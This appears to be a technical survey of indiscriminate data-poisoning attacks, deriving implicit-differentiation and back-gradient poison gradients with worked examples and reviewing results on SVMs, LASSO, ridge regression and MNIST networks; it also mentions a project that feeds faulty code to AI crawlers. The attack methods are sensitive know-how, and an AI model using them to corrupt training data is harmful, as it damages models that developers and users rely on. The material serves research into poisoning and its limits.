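# Why bilevel and influence-based data poisoning falters on deep neural networks

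## What the poisoner is trying to compute

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker places altered or invented examples where the model's developer will collect them, and training on those examples harms the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. In 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter by filling spam with words common in legitimate mail, which made the filter start blocking legitimate mail too.

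Exposure to poisoning has grown with the size of training sets. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, note that developers of neural networks collect much of their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. NIST judges that an attacker with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets in use. Some people are already trying to poison training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that in January 2026 a project began offering website owners faulty code to feed to AI companies' crawlers.

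An attacker who controls some of the training data must still decide what to put there. Mislabelled examples, the obvious choice, do almost nothing against neural networks. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with wrongly labelled digits making up 3% of the training set. Accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but by only 0.01 points for a convolutional network, a common type of neural network for images.

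The poisoner is trying to compute which set of examples, of all those they could submit, would most harm the trained model. Researchers have solved versions of this problem for simple models since 2012, but for years the same approach had little effect on deep networks. Then Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, altered 2.5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and cut a network's accuracy from 92% to 78%. They had first adapted the training routine to suit the calculation. Their result shows that computed poison can harm a deep network, but leaves open how much of the earlier failure came from the shape of the training problem and how much from the methods used to compute the poison.

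### The attacker's position

The attacker is usually assumed to know a lot but control little. In Lu and colleagues' version, the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and the training procedure, but not the test data. They can add points equal to a fraction of the training set, 3% by default, but cannot alter the clean ones. Engstrom and colleagues instead let the attacker overwrite 1,000 of 40,000 images. In both versions, the attacker must choose all the poisoned data before training begins and cannot respond to anything that happens during it.

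The victim then trains a model from new random weights on the clean and poisoned data together. The attack's success is measured by how far this model's test accuracy falls below that of a model trained on clean data alone. Lu and colleagues train both models with the same procedure, because a network trained for fewer steps is likely to underfit, and an underfitted network can be mistaken for a poisoned one.

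The budget is a natural benchmark for the damage. If poisoning 3% of the data lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points, the damage is disproportionate to the budget. Engstrom and colleagues remark that even this has been hard to achieve against large models.

*Indiscriminate* poisoning, which NIST classifies as an availability attack, aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. *Targeted* poisoning changes the model's output on chosen inputs, such as one photograph the attacker wants misclassified, and leaves its other behaviour mostly unchanged. Backdoor attacks differ from both because the attacker must also add a trigger pattern to the input once the model is in use.

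### Training as a search for low loss

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $w$. A loss function $L(D, w)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $w$ fits a dataset $D$, and training is a search for parameters that make the loss small. The standard method is gradient descent. At each step the developer's program computes the gradient $\nabla_w L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

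$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w L(D, w_t)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples instead of the whole dataset. The initial weights, the order of the data, and any cropping or flipping of the images are chosen at random, and the *seed* is the number that fixes these choices. Two runs with the same data but different seeds generally end with different parameters.

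How much this matters depends on the shape of the loss. A loss is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one. A *strongly convex* loss curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction, and it has exactly one minimizer. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights makes it strongly convex. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, describes this curvature. The Hessian of a strongly convex loss always has an inverse, but if a loss is flat in some direction at the minimum, its Hessian there has no inverse.

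Deep networks lack both kinds of convexity, as a small example shows. Suppose a model predicts the product of two parameters, $a \times b$, and the right answer is 6. The pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) fit equally well, as does every pair between them on the curve $ab = 6$. The midpoint of those two pairs, (1.5, 4.5), gives 6.75 and fits worse, which could not happen with a convex loss. The loss is constant along the curve, so the Hessian there cannot be inverted.

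### One problem inside another

The attacker's task now has a compact form. Let $D_{tr}$ be the clean training data, $D_p$ the poisoned points and $D_{val}$ a clean validation set that the attacker keeps aside. Then the attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

The part after "subject to" is the inner problem, in which the victim looks for parameters that minimize the loss on clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisoned points so that the resulting parameters do as badly as possible on clean data. An optimization problem whose objective depends on the solution of another is called a *bilevel* problem. Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds as best they can. The formulation is still in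 use, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) starts from it.

The attacker's objective already makes two substitutions. It uses the validation set in place of the test set, which the attacker does not have, and loss in place of accuracy, because accuracy jumps as individual predictions turn from right to wrong and so has no useful gradient. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, compared loss with the true error on a small three-class problem and found it a good approximation.

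A targeted attack changes only the outer problem. The attacker minimizes the loss on the chosen input, paired with the label they want the model to give it, instead of maximizing the loss on all inputs. Because the inner problem is the same, experiments with targeted attacks are good evidence on whether a method of computing poisons works at all, and on whether a poison keeps its effect when the victim trains again. They provide little evidence on how far overall accuracy can fall. Engstrom and colleagues call the indiscriminate goal strictly more challenging. It requires the poison to spoil predictions on thousands of images that the attacker has never seen.

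### The derivative that is hard to get

Solving the outer problem by trial and error would require the attacker to train a model to learn the effect of changing any one number in the poisoned data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 1,000 poisoned images contain about three million. Alternatively, a single gradient gives the effect of a small change to each of these numbers. This *poison gradient* is the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the poisoned data, taken through the effect of those data on the trained model.

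Take a single poisoned point $x$. It does not appear in the validation set, and for a network it affects the validation loss only by way of the trained parameters $w^*$. (In some other models, such as support vector machines with kernels, a training point can also enter the prediction directly, which adds a term.) The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{d\,L(D_{val}, w^*)}{d x} = \left(\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w^*)$$

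The last factor is the slope of the validation loss with respect to the parameters. It takes little compute, since backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in ordinary training, produces it in one pass over the validation data. The factor $\partial w^*/\partial x$ is harder to compute. It is the change in the trained parameters that would follow if the attacker altered $x$ slightly and the victim trained again. Muñoz-González and colleagues call it the main technical difficulty, but the attacker cannot leave it out. Lu and colleagues warn that plain alternating gradient steps, which ignore it, give the attacker a gradient of zero in practice.

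The factor is easy to find for a simple learner. Suppose the model is one number $w$, fitted to 99 clean numbers and one poisoned number $x$ by minimizing the sum of squared distances. The minimizer $w^*$ is the mean of all 100 numbers. Moving $x$ by 1 moves the mean by 0.01, so $\partial w^*/\partial x = 0.01$, regardless of the starting value of $w$ or the order of the data. If the validation set is a single number $v$ and the validation loss is $(w^* - v)^2/2$, the poison gradient is $0.01\,(w^* - v)$. The attacker moves $x$ in the direction that takes the mean further from $v$. A network has no such formula for $w^*$.

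Once the attacker can compute a poison gradient, the attack is a loop. Muñoz-González and colleagues begin with a copy of a training example and give it a wrong label, which stays fixed. They train the model, compute the gradient, and move the point a small step in the direction that increases the validation loss. If the point leaves the permitted range, they bring it back inside (a pixel, for example, cannot be brighter than white). They repeat these steps until the loss no longer rises appreciably.

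Researchers compute $\partial w^*/\partial x$ in two main ways. *Implicit differentiation* uses the inverse Hessian to find how the minimum of the training loss shifts when $x$ changes, given that the gradient is zero at the minimum. *Unrolling* treats training as a sequence of update steps and differentiates back through them.

### Four difficulties

On deep networks there are four separate candidates for what goes wrong, and they do not all have to do with nonconvexity.

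The inner problem has no single solution, but the expression $\partial w^*/\partial x$ presupposes one definite $w^*$ that shifts smoothly as $x$ changes. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) states that the implicit route requires an invertible Hessian at the optimum, which implies strong convexity at least in the neighbourhood. The paper adds that developers rarely train a network all the way to an optimum, because doing so takes too much computation. An attacker who uses the implicit formula therefore usually applies it where its conditions do not hold.

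Unrolling does not require the optimum, but it takes a lot of memory and computation and can be unstable. The backward pass needs the intermediate states of training, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that storing them naively would take terabytes even for a toy problem on MNIST. Differentiating through only the last few steps takes less memory and computation but introduces a bias, as Liao and colleagues note. The resource demands look like a limitation of the tools, but it is harder to tell whether the instability is too, because when Engstrom and colleagues computed exact derivatives through a standard training run, the values were often infinite.

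A third difficulty concerns *influence functions*, which use the inverse Hessian to estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if its developer slightly reweighted or altered one training point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that the estimate can fail when retraining would move the parameters far from their current values. The developer can check the estimate by making the change, retraining the model and comparing the result with the prediction.

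Finally, a derivative that is right for one training run may be of little use for the next. Engstrom and colleagues fix the data order and all other random choices so that they can trace a run backwards. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) likewise assumes that the order of the training examples stays the same before and after poisoning. A real victim picks their own seed, and perhaps a different architecture or a longer training schedule. Goldblum and colleagues report that one family of targeted attacks was brittle when the attacker did not know the victim's architecture and training settings. A new seed would make no difference for the mean of 100 numbers, because every completed run ends at the same value.

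## Convex learners and exact poison gradients, 2012 to 2017

For the mean of 100 numbers, an attacker can calculate the effect of a poisoned point directly from the formula for the solution. Most learners have no such formula, including logistic regression and the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. But both have convex training losses, which usually lets an attacker work out how the solution moves when a training point moves. Researchers published several attacks of this kind between 2012 and 2015. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues wrote that all earlier poisoning attacks of this type had targeted learners with convex objectives.

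### From zero slope to a poison gradient

Let $g(x, w)$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters $w$, when the training set contains the poisoned point $x$. The derivation starts from a model whose training has reached a minimum $w^*$. The slope there is zero:

$$g(x, w^*) = 0$$

Suppose the attacker moves $x$ slightly and the victim trains again. The slope at the new solution must also be zero. Moving $x$ changes the slope directly, and the shift in $w^*$ changes it too, so these two effects have to cancel. Differentiating the condition with respect to $x$ expresses this as

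$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x} + H\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x} = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. The term $\partial g/\partial x$ is the slope that the change in $x$ creates at the old solution, and $H$ gives the rate at which the slope changes as the parameters move. The result is a system of linear equations with $\partial w^*/\partial x$ as the unknown. If $H$ has an inverse, the solution is

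$$\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial x} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}$$

This is the factor that was missing from the chain rule for the poison gradient. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{d\,L(D_{val}, w^*)}{dx} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w^*)$$

The attacker can compute everything on the right-hand side from one trained model.

### A worked example

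Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights. In the smallest version, the model has one parameter $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$. Training minimizes half the sum of squared errors plus half of $w^2$. The clean points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and training on these alone gives $w = 5/6$. The attacker adds a point with input $x = 1$ and label $-1$.

The slope of the training loss is

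$$g(x, w) = (w - 1) + 2(2w - 2) + x(xw + 1) + w = (6 + x^2)\,w - 5 + x$$

At $x = 1$ the slope is zero when $w = 4/7$, or about 0.571. The Hessian is $6 + x^2 = 7$. The direct effect of $x$ on the slope is $2xw + 1 = 15/7$. The implicit formula then gives

$$\frac{dw^*}{dx} = -\frac{15/7}{7} = -\frac{15}{49} \approx -0.306$$

If the attacker moves the poisoned input from 1 to 1.1, the formula predicts a new solution of about 0.541. Refitting the model gives a value that differs only in the fourth decimal place. The formula is less accurate for large moves. For a move from 1 to 3, it predicts $-0.041$, while refitting gives 0.133. The attacker therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

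To turn this into an attack, let the validation set be the single clean point (1, 1), with half the squared error as the loss. The slope of that loss at $w = 4/7$ is $-3/7$, so the poison gradient is $(-15/49) \times (-3/7) = 45/343$, or about 0.13. The gradient is positive, so the attacker increases $x$. If inputs must lie between $-3$ and 3, the attack ends at $x = 3$, where the validation loss is 0.376, up from 0.092.

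An attacker who starts at $x = -1$ does much worse. The gradient there is negative, so the attack moves to $x = -3$, where the validation loss is only 0.109. The outer problem has two local maxima, even though the inner problem is strongly convex for every $x$. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that the bilevel problem is usually nonconvex even when the inner problem is convex. An exact gradient gives the direction of local improvement, but following it does not guarantee the best poison. Attacks on convex learners succeed anyway, so nonconvexity in the attacker's problem cannot by itself explain the failures on deep networks.

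### What each step assumes

The zero-slope condition assumes that the victim trains to convergence. Suppose the victim in the ridge example starts from $w = 0$ and takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. The step ends at $w = (5 - x)/10$, which is 0.4 when $x = 1$, and the true derivative of this half-trained model with respect to $x$ is $-0.1$. The implicit formula, evaluated at $w = 0.4$, gives $-0.257$, which has the right sign but is more than twice as large in magnitude. Real training always stops short of exact convergence, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the poison gradient may be too imprecise if the stopping rule is loose.

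Convexity also matters at this step because it lets the condition $g = 0$ replace the whole training problem. With a nonconvex loss, $g$ is also zero at worse local minima and at saddle points.

Differentiating the optimality condition assumes that the minimizer is unique and moves smoothly as the data change. Convexity alone does not ensure this, because a convex loss can have a flat bottom with many minimizers. Strong convexity ensures a single minimizer, but its path can still change direction abruptly if the loss has a kink.

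Solving the linear system assumes that the Hessian is invertible. Mei and Zhu (2015) justify this step with the implicit function theorem in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. In its simplest form, the theorem requires the slope $g$ to be continuously differentiable and the Hessian to have full rank. The trained parameters are then a unique function of the data in some neighbourhood of the current data, and the formula gives the derivative of that function. The theorem does not specify the size of the neighbourhood.

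Penalized logistic regression meets all these conditions, since its loss is smooth and strongly convex and a standard solver can bring the gradient very close to zero. Several other popular convex learners have objectives with kinks, which the early attacks on them had to work around.

### Support vector machines

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) attacked a learner whose loss has a kink. A support vector machine gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$, and the label $y$ is either 1 or $-1$. The hinge loss on a point is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. It is zero when $y f(x) \ge 1$, which means the point is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and it rises linearly as $y f(x)$ falls below 1. The slope is undefined at the kink, where $y f(x) = 1$.

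The attacker's objective is the hinge loss on the validation set. Its gradient includes only the points whose loss is above zero, since the others contribute nothing.

The training problem takes more care. A trained support vector machine divides its training points into three groups. Points well clear of the boundary have weight zero and do not affect the solution. Points exactly at the corner of the hinge, the margin support vectors, have intermediate weights. Points inside the margin or on the wrong side have the maximum weight $C$, a constant that the developer chooses. As long as no point changes group, the solution moves smoothly with the data. The zero-slope argument then carries over in a slightly different form, because each margin support vector must stay exactly on the margin when the poisoned point $x_c$ moves. Differentiating that requirement gives Biggio and colleagues the linear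 system

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b/\partial x_c \\ \partial \alpha_s/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc}/\partial x_c \end{bmatrix}$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the margin support vectors and $c$ for the poisoned point. The $\alpha$ are the weights on training points, $b$ is the constant term in the score, and each entry of $Q$ is the similarity of two points multiplied by both their labels. The matrix to be inverted has one row for each margin support vector plus one more. With 100 training points, it is small enough to invert quickly.

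The factor $\alpha_c$ on the right is the poisoned point's weight, which is zero if the point lies well clear of the boundary on the side that matches its false label. The gradient is then also zero, and the attack stalls.

The derivative is valid only while the groups stay the same, and it is hard to calculate how far the attacker can move the poison point before some point changes group. Biggio and colleagues therefore used small steps of fixed length. After each step, they updated the previous solution instead of training from scratch.

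They checked the method on artificial two-dimensional data with 25 training points per class. In two dimensions, one can retrain the machine with the poisoned point at every position on a grid and map the resulting error. Gradient ascent found reasonably good local maxima on this map for both linear and curved boundaries.

The main experiment used pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each run trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images and used another 500 for validation. The attack took an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and then altered its pixels. In the runs shown in the paper, one poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The starting image was already a random label flip, so the further rise in error during the attack came from the optimization. A 7 labeled "1" gradually lost the bend in its lower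 stroke and came to look more like a 1.

One image is about 1% of such a training set, so the damage was at least ten times the budget. The setting strongly favoured the attacker, who knew all the training data and faced a two-class linear model trained on only 100 examples. As more points were poisoned, up to about 8% of the data, the error grew steadily but varied a lot between runs. The paper attributes this variation to the small training and validation sets.

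### LASSO and ridge regression

Some learners have a smooth loss but a kinked penalty. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three linear models that differ only in the penalty. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights. LASSO penalizes their absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so developers use it to select features. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

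The absolute value has a kink at zero. For a weight of zero, any number between $-1$ and 1 is an acceptable slope for the penalty (a subgradient), and an attacker who had to try them all would face a very large number of possible directions. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the optimality condition settles the matter. At the minimum, the slope of the penalty must exactly cancel the slope of the squared error. The slope of the squared error is known, so only one value is left for the subgradient $r$:

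$$r = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_w \left[\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i) - y_i\big)^2\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of training points. The rest of the derivation is the same as before and ends in a linear system for the change in the weights. The ridge penalty adds curvature to this system but the LASSO penalty does not, so the LASSO system has a unique solution only if the data provide enough curvature.

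The attack adjusts several poisoned points one at a time over repeated passes, so it can revise an early point after the others have moved. An attack that adds points one by one and never returns to them cannot do this.

The test case was a detector for malicious PDF files. Its 114 features were counts of keywords in the file, capped at 20 and scaled to between 0 and 1. The cap limited how much an attacker could change a feature by adding keywords. Each training set had 300 files and each test set 5,000, and results were averaged over five random draws. Adding 75 poisoned files, so that poison made up 20% of the training data, raised the error of LASSO from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Randomly chosen files with flipped labels did far less damage.

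For the amount of poison used, this attack was much weaker than the one on support vector machines, since 20% poison raised the error by 18 percentage points. Its effect on feature selection was stronger. The paper compared the features each model selected before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and around 0 for sets that overlap no more than expected by chance. With less than 5% poison, the index for LASSO fell almost to zero. Ridge regression held up better, and the paper suggests that this is partly because it spreads its weights more evenly, which limits the influence of any one training point.

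Xiao and colleagues also ran the attack with a separate sample of 300 files in place of the victim's training data, and the results were much the same. An attacker with similar data could therefore prepare the poison without access to the victim's.

### Choosing the model the victim will learn

Mei and Zhu generalize these attacks to any learner with a convex and sufficiently regular objective, including learners with constrained parameters, provided that the attacker can vary the data continuously. Their method does not cover changing labels from one class to another. For constrained learners, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold at the solution of a constrained problem, replace the zero-slope condition. The attacker differentiates the equations in this set and solves the resulting linear system.

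Their attacker wants the victim to learn a particular set of weights, rather than to make the largest possible error, while changing the data as little as possible. The outer problem minimizes the distance between the learned weights and the target weights, plus a term for the total size of the changes.

In one experiment, a support vector machine trained on 1,600 wines predicted wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker wanted it to look as if only alcohol content mattered. The computed attack reached this target with an effort score of 370, compared with 515 for the simpler method of moving every wine to the nearest position that fitted the target model. In another experiment, the attacker wanted a logistic regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to ignore the word "credit". The computed attack had an effort score of 232, compared with 390 for setting the frequency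 of "credit" to zero in every email.

For ordinary linear regression, the attack sometimes has an exact formula and needs no gradient steps. Mei and Zhu used records of how many days a year Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000, which show a decline of about 0.1 days per year. The attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by flattening the fitted line. Minimizing the sum of squared changes does this with small adjustments across the whole series, while minimizing the sum of absolute changes does it with one large change to the final year.

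These experiments show that the implicit gradient can steer a convex learner precisely. They do not measure how much damage a few poisoned points can do, because the attacker could edit every training example.

### The cost of the inverse Hessian

All of these models are small. For a model with $p$ parameters, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. A logistic regression model for the ten MNIST digits has 7,850 parameters, so its Hessian has about 62 million entries and takes up roughly 250 megabytes. For a network with ten million parameters, the Hessian would take up about 400 terabytes, and inverting it would take around $10^{21}$ operations.

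The attacker can avoid most of this, as Muñoz-González and colleagues explain. The poison gradient does not require the inverse itself, only the inverse multiplied by one vector, the slope of the validation loss. The attacker can therefore solve

$$H v = \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w^*)$$

for the vector $v$, and then compute the poison gradient as $-(\partial g/\partial x)^\top v$. In the ridge example, $7v = -3/7$ gives $v = -3/49$, and multiplying by $-15/7$ gives 45/343, as before.

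The conjugate gradient method solves such a system by successive improvement. It starts from a guess for $v$ and refines it, and at each iteration it needs only the product of $H$ with some vector $z$. This product is the rate at which the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters move in the direction $z$, so the attacker can estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

$$H z \approx \frac{g(x,\, w^* + hz) - g(x,\, w^*)}{h}$$

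with a small number $h$. The same trick yields the product with $\partial g/\partial x$. The attacker never writes down the Hessian and stores only a few vectors of length $p$. Each iteration costs about as much as two passes over the training data. The number of iterations depends on the Hessian, and the method works best when the curvature is positive in every direction and does not vary too widely between them. A strongly convex learner guarantees the positive curvature.

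Conjugate gradients remove much of the computational obstacle, but not the need to train to convergence. This is partly why Muñoz-González and colleagues still considered the implicit approach impractical for neural networks.

### Convex poisoning in 2026

Researchers still use convex learners to test methods for bilevel problems, and the computations are now quick. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) presents a method for inner problems that are convex but may have kinks or more than one minimizer. The method adds a small squared penalty, which makes the minimizer unique, and replaces the kinked term with a smooth approximation. It gradually shrinks both modifications towards zero, so the problem it solves approaches the original one.

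They tried it on a poisoning attack against elastic-net regression, using artificial data with 50 features and 100 training points. The attacker could change every numerical training label, but the total change was limited to about 3% of the size of the labels. The average validation error rose from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the version of the algorithm. Trying 2,000 random changes of the permitted size raised it to only 11.3. The computed attacks took between about 3 and 48 seconds on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the fastest version did as much damage as the slower ones.

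Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poisoned ridge regression on four real datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. Ridge regression satisfies every assumption of the implicit formula, but they did not use the formula because it would have required training the model to convergence for each new gradient. They differentiated through a shortened training run instead.

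## First attacks on whole networks, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to poison data by differentiating through a shortened training run, a method they called back-gradient optimization. Until then, researchers had poisoned deep networks only by freezing every layer except the last and attacking the logistic classifier that remained. Back-gradient optimization accounts for all the network's weights. It did considerable damage to a very small network but almost none to a convolutional one.

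### Running training backwards

The attack uses the same loop as attacks on convex learners and changes only how the attacker computes the poison gradient. The technique came from research on tuning hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the strength of a penalty.

The attacker first trains the model for a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, $T$, with the poisoned point $x$ in the training set. The run can stop well before convergence. The attacker then works back from the last step to the first while updating two quantities. The vector $a$ is the sensitivity of the validation loss to the weights at the current stage of the run, and $d$ is the part of the poison gradient collected so far. They start at

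$$a = \nabla_w L(D_{val}, w_T), \qquad d = 0$$

For each training step, the attacker makes three updates in this order:

$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, H a$$

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\, g(x, w)$$

As before, $g$ is the slope of the training loss, $H$ is its Hessian and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The first line adds the effect of $x$ through this one training step. The step moved the weights by $-\eta g$, so a slightly different $x$ would have moved them by a slightly different amount, and $a$ converts that difference into a change in the validation loss. The second line computes the sensitivity of the validation loss to the weights before the step, and the third recovers those weights by undoing the step. After $T$ rounds, $d$ is the poison gradient for the shortened run.

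In the ridge regression example, with $x = 1$, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, three training steps take the weight to 0.4, 0.52 and 0.556. Full training would take it to 0.571. The slope of the validation loss at 0.556 is $-0.444$. Working backwards from there gives contributions to the poison gradient of 0.091 from the last step, 0.024 from the middle step and 0.004 from the first. The total is 0.119, while the implicit formula gives 0.131 for the fully trained model.

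The early steps contribute little because the second line multiplies the sensitivity by $1 - 0.1 \times 7 = 0.3$ at each step. With a strongly convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the sensitivity always shrinks, so a shortened run can give nearly the right gradient. A network's loss can curve downwards in some directions, where the multiplier is greater than 1 and the early steps may matter most.

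The third line saves memory by recovering the earlier weights one step at a time instead of storing them. For a network with ten million parameters, storing the weights from 200 steps would take about 8 gigabytes. The recovery in the published algorithm is approximate because it uses the gradient at the later weights, while the original training step used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the ridge example, it goes back from 0.556 to 0.545 instead of 0.52. This error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so it matters much less when the training steps are small.

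The method's running time grows in proportion to $T$ but hardly depends on how many pixels the attacker can change. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, compare it with carrying the derivatives forward during training, which needs no backward pass but multiplies the work by the number of values being optimized. In their MNIST experiments, they optimized 350 images at once, or 274,400 pixel values.

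### The experiments of 2017

Muñoz-González and colleagues first attacked two linear classifiers and a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The tasks were to recognize spam in Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and to tell ransomware from harmless programs. Each model trained on only 100 examples, and the attacker added up to 20 poisoned ones. The attacker differentiated through 200 training steps for the network and 80 or 100 for the linear models.

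With 15% poison, the error on Spambase rose to about 30% for the linear models and 25% for the network. On the ransomware task, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

The ten-neuron network has a nonconvex loss. Reordering its hidden neurons alone gives more than three million weight settings with identical outputs. A nonconvex loss is therefore not enough to protect a model against this kind of attack.

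It is less clear how much of the damage came from the poison gradient, since the poisoned points also had wrong labels. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, repeated the attack on a ten-neuron network, using seven datasets with 100 to 300 training examples each and 10% poison. Average accuracy was 96% on clean data, 90% with random label flips and 88% with back-gradient poison. On four of the seven datasets, the two attacks gave the same accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Average test loss was higher with back-gradient poison than with label flips, at 0.42 against 0.32, but only part of this extra loss corresponded to extra mistakes.

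The gradient contributed more in the 2017 tests on MNIST. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained logistic regression on 1,000 images of all ten digits. Adding up to 60 poisoned images, less than 6% of the data, nearly doubled the error and raised it far more than random label flips did. In another test, the attacker aimed only to make the model read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%.

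They then attacked a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. To keep the computation manageable, they used only the digits 1, 5 and 6, with 1,000 training images and 10 poisoned ones. The attack optimized the poisoned images one at a time, in two passes. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%.

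Both models faced the same amount of poison, so the small budget cannot fully explain why the network resisted the attack. The images optimized against logistic regression had visibly changed, while those optimized against the network looked the same as the originals. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that this difference may reflect the shape of the network's decision function, since tiny changes to an image can also fool a trained network. But the images would also look the same if the optimization had made little progress.

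They called the experiment a proof of concept and said the main limitation of their work was the lack of an extensive evaluation on deep networks. The experiment used one architecture, three digits and five random splits of the data.

### The MNIST benchmark of 2022

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on all ten MNIST digits. They set aside 18,000 of the 60,000 training images as the attacker's validation set and compared several attacks with the same 3% budget. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each model lost and, in brackets, how long the poison took to compute.

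| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 (27 hours) | 0.37 (239 hours) | 0.09 (2,153 hours) |
| TGDA | 2.79 (1.1 hours) | 1.50 (15 hours) | 1.11 (75 hours) |

Without poison, the three models had accuracies of 92.35%, 98.04% and 99.13%.

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network ran for about three months and caused nine extra mistakes on 10,000 test images. A difference that small could easily be chance. Much of the running time comes from optimizing poisoned images one by one, which is slow for any model, and the attack took more than a day even on logistic regression.

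Lu and colleagues proposed total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), which alternates between training a simulated victim and improving the poison with the implicit formula. It uses conjugate gradients to avoid inverting the Hessian. The attacker trains a second network to turn clean images into poisoned ones that keep their correct labels, rather than adjusting the pixels directly. This network produces the whole batch of poisoned images in one pass.

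TGDA did four times as much damage as back-gradient optimization to the three-layer network and twelve times as much to the convolutional one, in a small fraction of the time. Both attacks used the same networks, data and budget, so much of the earlier failure must have come from the attack method. TGDA also uses the implicit formula, whose conditions do not hold on networks, so the formula can evidently help an attacker even when it does not give the true derivative.

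It is hard to say which of TGDA's differences from the older attack matters most. One important step is pretraining the network that makes the poison to reproduce clean images, so that the attack starts from realistic ones. Without this step, the damage fell from 1.11 to 0.41 points for the convolutional network and from 2.79 to 0.26 points for logistic regression.

The attacker's objective also matters. Lu and colleagues tested a simpler attack, Min-max, which maximizes the loss on the poisoned training set instead of the validation loss. This objective is easier to optimize, but the attacker can raise the training loss by making the poisoned images hard to fit while the model still classifies clean images well. Min-max lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points, but the convolutional network became 0.42 points more accurate.

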